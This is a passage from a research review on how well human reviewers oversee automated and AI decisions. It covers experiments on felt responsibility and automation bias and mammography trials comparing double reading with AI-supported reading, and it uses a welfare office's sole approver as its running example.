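In both of these designs, the human began before the machine had finished its work. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) put participants in a position closer to an approver's. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that flew by itself. In every video the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one open, depending on the group.

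The researchers simulated the AI so that it always left the correct action available, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Every participant therefore had a crash to judge, and afterwards rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. All four groups paired one human with a machine, so the experiment shows how felt responsibility varies with how much choice the machine leaves the human, but it did not test the effect of having colleagues.

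Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not detectably differ from one another. Having one real alternative was apparently enough to increase people's sense of responsibility. Participants with only one action also felt less able to foresee or understand the crash, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and it.

Participants could not have prevented the last crash by choosing a different action. Those who had several actions to choose from did not know this, so they accepted responsibility for the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect by adding pseudo-choices, which make users feel responsible without giving them any influence. An "edit" button that nobody has time to use might have this effect in the welfare office.

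Participants with only one available action could still reject it, but they seldom did. Faas and colleagues list 22 rejections in that group and 11, 6 and 11 in the groups with two, four and six actions. These add up to 50, although their discussion gives a total of 44. Both totals are below 2% of all decisions. The researchers suggest that people rarely rejected everything because doing nothing could not rescue the drone.

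The comparison with a sole approver is difficult. When an official who can only accept or reject a letter rejects it, the man keeps his benefits while someone looks at the case again. In this respect she is closer to the participant with two actions, who felt as responsible as one with six, than to the participant with one open action. She becomes more like the participant with one open action if each rejection takes her an hour of paperwork and her manager sends the same letter back the next morning.

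Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility makes it possible to compare these feelings with how much the participants could contribute. If participants chose the six actions equally often over all the videos, and rejections are ignored, a participant left with *k* actions can determine at most log *k* / log 6 of the choice.

| Actions left open | Largest possible human share of the choice | Felt responsibility |
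|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | lower than in the other groups |
| 2 | 39% | no reliable difference from four or six |
| 4 | 77% | no reliable difference from two or six |
| 6 | 100% | no reliable difference from two or four |

Each action the machine removes reduces how much a person can contribute to the outcome, but participants felt less responsible only when they had no alternative left. An office could therefore hand most of a decision to software without its officials feeling any less responsible.

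Feelings sometimes match the formula. In two laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, participants classified items with the help of systems of varying ability. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with how responsible participants judged themselves to be. The exception was people who classified poorly and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result. Likewise, if an official is worse than the software at spotting undeclared income, a strong sense of responsibility could lead her to reject sound letters.

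In the drone experiment, participants given a single action decided faster and more accurately than the rest, which was inevitable because the system was always right. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy. It is unclear whether people who felt less responsible blamed the AI instead. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that judgments of the AI did not differ between groups, but their results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

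### A colleague who can see the machine's work

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of having a colleague by comparing how students worked with AI alone and in pairs. The participants were 20 computer science students, in ten pairs of acquaintances. Each student worked on programming problems for 17 minutes under each of three conditions: alone with an AI assistant, with their partner and a private assistant each, and with their partner and a shared assistant. When they shared an assistant, both students saw all the questions and replies.

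After each task, the students rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them. The researchers also counted how many lines of code came entirely from the AI and how many suggestions the students used, discussed or followed up.

| Condition | Felt responsibility for understanding (1 to 7) | Code written by the AI | Suggestions taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
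| Alone with an assistant | 2.80 | 23.1% | 83.1% |
| Two students, private assistants | 2.60 | 1.2% | 45.0% |
| Two students, shared assistant | 6.05 | 1.4% | 67.2% |

Having a partner did not change how responsible students felt when their assistants were private, but the rating more than doubled when both students could see the same exchange. One participant said that being watched would make them try to understand the code first, and another did not want to look dependent on AI in front of a fellow programmer. These students were describing accountability more than the weight of a decision, since they expected someone to notice if they copied an answer they did not understand.

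Students in the pairs with private assistants felt no more responsible than when they worked alone, but hardly any of their code came from the AI. Perhaps having someone to talk to was enough to change how they worked. One pair, however, took 56% of its code from the AI, and one of its members said that they had asked the AI out of habit.

The figures for code are imprecise, since the interval for students working alone runs from 4.4% to 66.5%. Within a single ninety-minute session, students felt less responsible from one task to the next and used more of the AI's code. An approver who reads machine-written letters every day has far more time to change in the same way. Pairs completed no more of each problem than students working alone, so the same amount of work took twice the labour.

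The rating of 6.05 and the Jena experiment measure different feelings. The rating measures how obliged people felt to understand a suggestion before using it, which concerns the quality of a check. The Jena experiment measured how responsible people felt for an unfair division, which is a result. A colleague could make an official feel less responsible for the result but more obliged to check. If the supervisor sees only the finished letter, the official has someone to share the blame with, but if the supervisor can also see that the official never opened the bank statements, the official has a reason to open them. The programming experiment had no condition without AI, so it cannot show whether a visible partner influences people who use AI more than people who do not.

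### How onlookers judge the human

Onlookers tend to hold a person who works with a machine more responsible than that person does. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave an employee called Jo 64.1 points of responsibility when Jo worked with an AI system, but gave themselves only 55.6 in the same position. With a human colleague, the figures were 55.1 and 45.3. Both ratings were higher with the AI system, but the gap between them makes outsiders' ratings a poor substitute for an approver's own.

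In Jena, recipients, who stood to lose money, considered a person who decided alone more responsible than a person who decided with a computer. The deciders also thought that the computer reduced their responsibility. Recipients still held the human far more responsible than the computer.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, used a setting closer to the welfare office. In their study, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a fictional legal case in which the decision gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, the AI only found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence independently. In the second, the AI gave a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious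 procedural errors before confirming the result. Readers rated both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Role of the AI | Responsibility of the human reviewer | Responsibility of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends, with reasons | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Between the first and second versions, the reviewer's rating fell by about as much as the AI's rose. Between the second and third, the AI's rating rose by 1.54, but the reviewer's fell by only 0.57. Readers rated the reviewer in the third version, who comes closest to a sole approver of finished work, just below the middle of the scale.

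The fall in Liu and Li's study is consistent with the bank studies, where the human's responsibility rating was higher with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human coworker with a machine, while Liu and Li kept a single reviewer and gave the machine more to do. A person can bear more responsibility alongside a machine than alongside a coworker, and still bear less as the machine does more of the work.

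Liu and Li caution that the three versions differed in the AI's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so the ratings cannot show which of these mattered. Readers who were told that the reviewer mainly checks for procedural errors may well have excused the reviewer because the job was narrow, regardless of who or what prepared the file. The readers were aged 18 to 35 and had no legal expertise, and the responsibility score combined blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. The researchers kept 300 of the 318 records they screened, and could not reconstruct why they had dropped the other 18 or whether those people had already read a version of the case.

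### Explaining the remaining differences

The form of the scale may account for much of the disagreement between the Jena and bank results, but participants in Jena also made a real choice for money, whereas those in the bank studies imagined one. Accepting blame for an imagined mistake has no consequences, while a real loan officer with a career to protect might blame the software. This could have raised all the ratings in the bank studies. It explains the difference between ratings with software and with a human colleague less well, because blaming oneself had no consequences in either case. The Jena rating was also partly hypothetical, since participants had to suppose an outcome that might not have occurred.

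Timing is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. The Jena participants answered before they knew the result, while those in the bank studies answered after an audit had found a mistake. Learning about a harm may prompt people to look for someone to blame, and blaming a machine is unsatisfying. In the drone experiment, all participants had seen the crash, yet those with a single action still rated their responsibility lower, so knowing about a harm does not by itself make people feel highly responsible. But none of these experiments asked the same people, or comparable groups, both before and after they knew the outcome, which would be necessary to show whether hindsight produces the gap.

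A third difference, which may matter more, is that everyone in Jena knew who had done what, because the selfish division required both deciders to choose it. The bank's employees knew only that their team had made a mistake. Participants had to guess who was at fault, and believing that the AI merely follows its instructions could have led them to blame the human more. If that explains the gap, it should shrink when records show what each party did. Software in the welfare office would probably keep records showing that both contributed to the error, the machine by misreading the deposit and the official by accepting the letter.

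The order of events also separates an approver from an equal partner. In Jena, person and computer chose without seeing each other's choice, so people could leave fairness to the partner, as in other paired games. This would explain why a computer relieved people as much as a human did. It made their choice less likely to be pivotal, to the same degree, even though few people would regard it as a moral partner. (Kirchkamp and Strobel cite interviews by Friedman in 1995 in which 21% of computer science students held a computer morally responsible for wrongdoing.)

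A sole approver cannot leave fairness to her machine partner, because it has already made its choice and she can see the letter on her screen. If the letter is wrong and she accepts it, it will certainly go out. She may therefore feel less relief than the participants in Jena did, provided she considers that the letter might be wrong. If seeing finished work makes her think there is nothing to decide, she may feel more like the overseer who had only one available action.

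A better test would have either one official or three review the same machine-written letters, and the same letters again with a human caseworker named as the drafter. The officials would rate how responsible they felt, and how responsible they considered their colleagues and the drafter, on separate scales before deciding and again after an error came to light. Nyilasy and colleagues call for research on larger teams and hierarchies, and expect the effect to depend on approval rules and on the visibility of the human's power to override the AI. Given the Jena result, it is unsafe to assume that an approver feels fully responsible for a decision merely because her only partner is a machine.

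## Experiments on how carefully people check a machine's work

An official who feels fully responsible protects the man with the bank records only if she also looks for the error in his letter. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied such checking by planting errors in a machine's work and counting how many of the errors people catch. The early studies used simple warning systems in simulated cockpits and control rooms, which are very different from software that drafts letters. They are still relevant because several of them tested whether two people catch more errors than one, which recent experiments with AI advice seldom test.

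### A cockpit with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each sat alone at a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed the action to take.

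Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The eight trials lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid gave no signal for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students could discover all 12 failures by looking elsewhere on the same screen.

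| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six without a signal | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six events in the first row, so general boredom cannot explain why only the students with the aid missed so many. These students also underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Almost a quarter of them still followed all six wrong instructions. An official who says that the software makes mistakes may therefore do little to find them.

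The students nevertheless did better overall with the aid. On ordinary events, those with the aid responded correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for those without it. On the twelve events where the aid failed, the totals imply rates of 47% with the aid and 98.6% without it. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the two groups do equally well when 0.127(1 − *f*) = 0.516*f*, which gives *f* ≈ 20%. Students would do better without the aid only above that share, and the actual share was 12%. The estimate assumes that people would keep deferring to a worse aid and that all errors are equally serious. A welfare office should not weigh all errors equally, because overlooking some undeclared income loses it money, while wrongly stopping a man's benefits may make him lose his home.

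After the session, the students with the aid rated their agreement with statements that it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This is unusually direct evidence that handing responsibility to a machine is associated with poor checking, but it comes from only 39 people, who answered after the task. Their answers may also reflect how they divided the work with the aid more than how responsible they felt. A student who had left the gauges to the aid would agree whether or not she felt answerable for the result. The belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated with errors almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59), so trust and off-loaded responsibility are hard to separate.

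Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. Skitka describes the reverse in her text, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs in her table suggest that doubting the aid protected against errors.

### One person against two

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both members they were responsible for monitoring.

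The crews did no better than the lone students on either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events without a signal, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two crew members had each missed 31% of the events independently and had spoken up about the rest, together they would have missed about 10%. An improvement that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews. The second person must have tended to miss the same events as the first, paid less attention, or noticed events without getting the message to the person at the buttons.

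This result is evidence against assuming that adding a second person makes the check safer. It only partly supports the claim that a lone person is more alert. If two people together catch no more errors than one, each may be contributing less than a lone worker would, but the lone students in this experiment still missed many of the aid's errors. The claimant's safety depends on how many errors get past everyone checking, and that number was about the same for pairs as for students working alone.

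The experiment also varied the students' training. Students who had learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those who had learned that they *must* verify them followed 3.31. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error. Perhaps a warning helps less with omission errors because a missing signal gives people nothing to doubt.

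The crew results later appeared in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000). A parallel NASA study of professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, which makes it harder to dismiss the students' errors as inexperience. However, no pilots flew alone in that study, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped.

European law uses both of these remedies. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), overseers of high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's training results suggest that such awareness helps against wrong recommendations but less against problems the system never flags. The article also refers to "separate verification" by at least two people, with exemptions in areas such as policing and asylum. This differs from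 the arrangement in Skitka's crews, whose members watched one display together and made no independent checks.

### What a partner does to effort

Skitka counted errors but did not record how much each crew member checked. In 2016, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded these checks in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, using 36 people, nearly all of them students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. Among other tasks, they monitored a system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Half of them worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

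People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner fully checked 85. Over the 48-minute session, lone workers began to check slightly more and those with partners slightly less. Findings like these are the best support for the prediction that a sole approver checks carefully. Lone workers also agreed much more strongly that they were solely responsible for the monitoring (a median of 4 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.5). But the researchers asked this to confirm that the instructions had worked, so the answers may show only that people knew whether they had a partner. Motivation and the sense of being liable did not differ detectably between the groups.

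The two members of a pair together checked 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 checked by a lone worker. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The system made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment measured how diligently people checked its work, but not how many errors they would have caught.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two further experiments, this time with automation failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of a pair were no better than those of one person.

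This loss of effort can cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. Let *c* be the share of errors that a lone reviewer catches, and *L* the fraction of that performance each reviewer loses when there is a partner. If the two catch errors independently, the pair catches 1 − [1 − (1 − *L*)*c*]² of them. This is the same share as a lone reviewer catches when *c* = (1 − 2*L*)/(1 − *L*)², or about 89% if *L* = 25%.

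| Share of errors a lone reviewer catches | Each of two, after losing a quarter | The two together |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 92% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 40% |

A second reviewer who slackens by a quarter adds nothing if one person nearly always gets the check right, but adds a good deal if the check is hard. The failure of pairs in control-room experiments, where the task is as easy as reading a gauge, may therefore not carry over to the welfare office, where an official has to work out, for example, that a deposit was a loan from a brother. Even there, a second official adds nothing if both overlook the same kinds of error, as Skitka's crews may have done.

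### Looking without seeing

The monitors at the chemical plant worked side by side, whereas officials in a chain usually check finished work in turn. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested people who inspected work after a machine had. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects in red. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

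Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image with the mouse, spent similar amounts of time on the search and agreed that they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that people who worked after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an office would not detect the problem by logging how long its approver had each file open or by asking her how responsible she felt.

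The evidence for this is still thin. The reported test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the difference counts as significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction. They had also predicted shorter and less complete searches but did not find them. But 90 minutes is a short time to become complacent, and students who know they are being studied may try harder than employees do.

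A human predecessor can have a similar effect. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, second inspectors checked less often over time and missed more defects than people working alone. So replacing an excellent caseworker with excellent software may change a director's checking less than automation bias would suggest.

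### Making one person answerable

If working with others weakens effort, an employer might try to restore it by making individuals answer for their results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students at a simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, the study's measures of automation bias. Accountability helped when it concerned the quality of the decisions. An official who must explain to her manager only why she processed few letters this week does not have the same reason to check them.

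Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less success with professional pilots flying a simulated modern cockpit. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who reported that they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This is the closest these studies come to showing that people who feel responsible check more carefully. But the researchers found the pattern only when they looked back through the data, and cause and effect could run the other way, since careful pilots have good reason to describe themselves as accountable.

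The control-room experiments found that making individual effort visible helped. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people who believed a second person was monitoring the same system checked it less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. The effect was smaller if they expected feedback on their own monitoring. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people who had a partner but expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs then outperformed individuals. So a chain of officials may keep the advantage of having several checkers if it records what each member checked. The visible partner in the programming study by Daryanto and colleagues may have worked in the same way.

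In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling people they are responsible is enough to make them check an AI's work carefully. They had 96 licensed physicians in China diagnose ten written cases. For each case, a physician first made a diagnosis, then saw the advice and reasoning of GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and could revise the diagnosis if the two disagreed. A statement at the start, reinforced by prompts during the cases, set out how clinicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. The control group saw neither the statement nor the prompts. A fourth group, called "dynamic", saw a reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed.

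| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control group, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No allocation (control) | 59.2% | |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

Declaring the physicians fully responsible made no detectable difference, much as in the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues. But each group had only 24 physicians, and the interval includes both a useful gain and a worrying loss. The reminder did better, by about one and a quarter correct diagnoses in ten. An office could copy it only if its official formed her own opinion before reading the letter, because a disagreement between the two triggers the reminder.

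Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, so the experiment cannot show that the reminder worked by making physicians feel more responsible. Nor does it show that they checked more carefully. Physicians in the reminder group changed their diagnosis in response to the AI more often than those in the control group, so they may have gained simply by accepting good advice. But the group with equal responsibility revised about as often as the reminder group and ended 22 points lower. Liu and Wu suspect, but have not shown, that sharing responsibility made these physicians less careful.

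Their confidence figures raise another doubt. By the published definition, the average gap between a physician's confidence and the correctness of each diagnosis was only 0.04 in the reminder group, on a scale from 0 to 1. These physicians got 28% of their diagnoses wrong, so a gap that small would require them to be nearly certain whenever they were right and to have almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. Perhaps the researchers averaged confidence and correctness separately before taking the difference. The accuracy figures do not depend on this calculation, but a larger study should replicate them before any hospital redesigns its software around them.

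### Reviewers of current AI advice

Recent experiments confirm Skitka's basic result in tasks closer to office work. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online through Prolific on decisions about tutoring. On questions the AI got wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group who did not. Expertise gave limited protection. When participants saw the AI's label without an explanation, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong on average, compared with 75.5% for the online participants.

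Better presentation does not necessarily help people find errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that showed increasingly rich information about the AI's advice. Between the least and most informative interfaces, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, while the share of correct advice they accepted rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. People agreed with the AI more often overall, but did not become detectably better at telling good advice from bad.

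The analysis implies that the AI was right in three quarters of the trials, which would mean that people's accuracy rose from about 62% to about 67%. Always accepting the advice would have given 75%. As in Skitka's cockpit study, deferring more to the machine raised average accuracy but let more of its errors through. A manager who looks only at the average would see an improvement, even though claimants whose letters contain those errors are worse off.

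The effort of rejecting a suggestion also affects what people accept. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, those who had to correct the AI errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. An office that makes rejecting a letter harder than accepting it runs the same risk. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, the same direction as the results in Skitka's table.

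One recent result is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court claims that defendants had not answered. With the tool, reviewers were 6% more accurate on average and took over 25% less time for each requirement. They raised fewer false alarms and showed no sign of overlooking more defects, but the cases contained so few defects that one or two could change that finding. A tool can therefore save time without an obvious loss of care, but rare errors matter most for a sole approver and are the hardest to study.

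People seem to resist wrong advice better when they have already answered for themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. Teams more often failed to take correct advice, in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. A first answer gives people something to compare with the machine's, much as an independent check does.

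This protection weakened when several AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and teams then abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected or ignored correct advice in 64.5% of cases. An office that replaced the supervisor with a second AI system might therefore make its approver more confident in errors that both systems share.

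None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared one human reviewer with two. The closest recent evidence concerns advice from a colleague who does not share the decision. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) added a second opinion to an AI's recommendation. When people always received a second opinion, they followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected more correct advice, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When they could choose whether to ask a colleague, they sometimes avoided the AI's errors without rejecting more of its good advice. In the welfare office, this would mean leaving the decision with one official and letting her call the lawyer when a letter makes her hesitate, though that would not help her catch a wrong letter that raises no doubts.

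## Medical review by one person with a machine or by two people

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and some now use one radiologist and a machine instead. These programmes have compared the two arrangements with real patients, a comparison that recent experiments leave out. Researchers can count the cancers each arrangement finds, its false alarms and the cancers that surface later. These counts measure errors and workload, but not how responsible the radiologists felt. A good machine can also improve the counts when the radiologist merely goes along with it.

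### How two readers settle a disagreement

In German mammography screening, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, which is called double reading. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that conferences at 12 screening sites discussed 11.8% of examinations and recalled 4.2% of women. Nearly two thirds of the cases that one or both readers thought suspicious therefore did not lead to a recall.

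Double reading provides an independent check, which the chain of officials in the welfare office lacked. The two readers confer only after each has committed to a judgment, so neither can wait to see what the other thinks.

### One reader with an early detection program

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, offered an early way to replace the second reader, but its reputation was mixed. In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that it produced more false positives and did not significantly improve sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers find, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008).

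The CADET II trial then compared one reader using such software with two readers. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) report randomly assigning 31,057 women at three centres in England. Most of these women had their films read both ways.

| | Two readers | One reader with software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
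| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The two arrangements together found 227 cancers, so both must have found 170 of them. Double reading found another 29, and the single reader with software found another 28 in other women. Either arrangement alone would have missed about one in eight of these cancers, and nobody counted the ones that both missed.

The comparison included 28,204 women, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference in recall rates comes to about 140 extra recalls. A lone reader might recall more women to be safe because nobody shares the blame for a missed cancer. The software's marks could equally have prompted the extra recalls, as Fenton's result suggests. The trial removed the second reader and added the software at the same time, so it can't separate the two explanations.

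### Which images one Swedish radiologist read alone

The largest randomised evidence on current AI comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

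| Examinations in the AI group | Number | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score 1 to 9 | 48,875 (92.1%) | One |
| Risk score 10 | 3,800 (7.2%) | Two |
| No score, mostly because the software failed | 368 (0.7%) | Two |

Over 90% of the examinations had a single reader, but most of the cancers were probably among the rest, which two radiologists read. Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on an interim analysis from 2023, lists 208 cancers in the group with risk score 10. Study notes are a weak source, but the number fits the published rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women for the AI group in that analysis, or about 244 cancers in some 40,000 women. On these figures, two radiologists read the images for about 85% of the cancers found in the AI group. Lone readers would have found about one cancer per thousand examinations and spent nearly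 all their time confirming that low-risk images were normal.

A reader working alone could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Such meetings took place for 3.8% of examinations in the AI group and 3.7% in the control group, so cases went to colleagues about as often with one reader as with two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presented the final results in January 2026 and added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that readers overlooked and cancers that grew quickly after the examination.

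| | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group did at least as well on every measure with 44% fewer readings. The result for interval cancers is the least certain. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This just meets the trial's condition that the new arrangement be no more than 20% worse, and a moderate increase in missed cancers is still possible.

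Sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The interval cancer rates imply about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so might have surfaced in a later round, and others might never have caused illness. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole difference.

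The researchers built some deference to the AI into the design, though a critic of sole approval might expect deference to have spoiled these results. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues hoped this would create a "beneficial bias" that made radiologists slower to raise false alarms on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones. The marks showing where the AI had detected possible cancer stayed hidden until the radiologists had finished looking, so they formed a first opinion of each image knowing its risk score but without seeing the marks.

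The same radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. They were instructed to recall every woman the AI placed in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Two radiologists read each of these women's images, so the figure doesn't show how readily a radiologist working alone would overrule the AI.

MASAI had no group in which two radiologists read every image with AI. The improvement over ordinary double reading could therefore come entirely from the AI, and a second reader might have found even more cancers.

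### The machine as a second reader

Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm has replaced the second radiologist more directly. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that a radiologist supported by AI has assessed screening mammograms there since June 2023. According to AuntMinnie, the change followed a study led by Karin Dembrower in which AI replaced one of two radiologists as an independent reader. Eisemann and colleagues report that the radiologist and AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

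An independent machine reader works separately from the radiologist and prepares nothing for approval. The equivalent in the welfare office would be for the official to study the man's bank records without seeing the software's conclusion, then compare it with her own. If the two disagree, somebody has to look again. This takes more of the official's time than reading a finished letter, but she can't defer to the software while forming her own conclusion.

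### Two German readers with AI

The German PRAIM study kept both human readers for every image. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. They assigned an examination to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software. Only one reader used it for 152,970 women, and both did for 107,769. The AI group's results therefore reflect the work of pairs of radiologists with AI rather than lone approvers.

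After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Most of the reported advantage in detection therefore depends on a statistical correction, although several other methods of analysis also showed an advantage. The comparison was not randomised, and some radiologists read the easy images with the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because that made the consensus conference easier. Vara, which makes the AI software, contributed to the study.

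How radiologists responded to the AI is more informative here than the overall rates. The software labelled about six in ten examinations in the AI group as normal. It also had a "safety net" alert, which appeared only if a radiologist had called an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, or 48%. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of those cases. A second radiologist also read each image and might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

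Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images labelled normal, 30 seconds on unlabelled ones and 99 seconds when the safety net was involved. The 16 seconds could reflect inattention, or a sensible use of time on images with little to find. The radiologists did question some of the normal labels, sending 8,032 of those examinations to a consensus conference and finding 20 cancers among them.

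Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the images the AI labelled normal, which came from more than half of all examinations. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%. But those 20 women, about 1% of the 1,679 with cancer in the AI group, would have left with a false all-clear.

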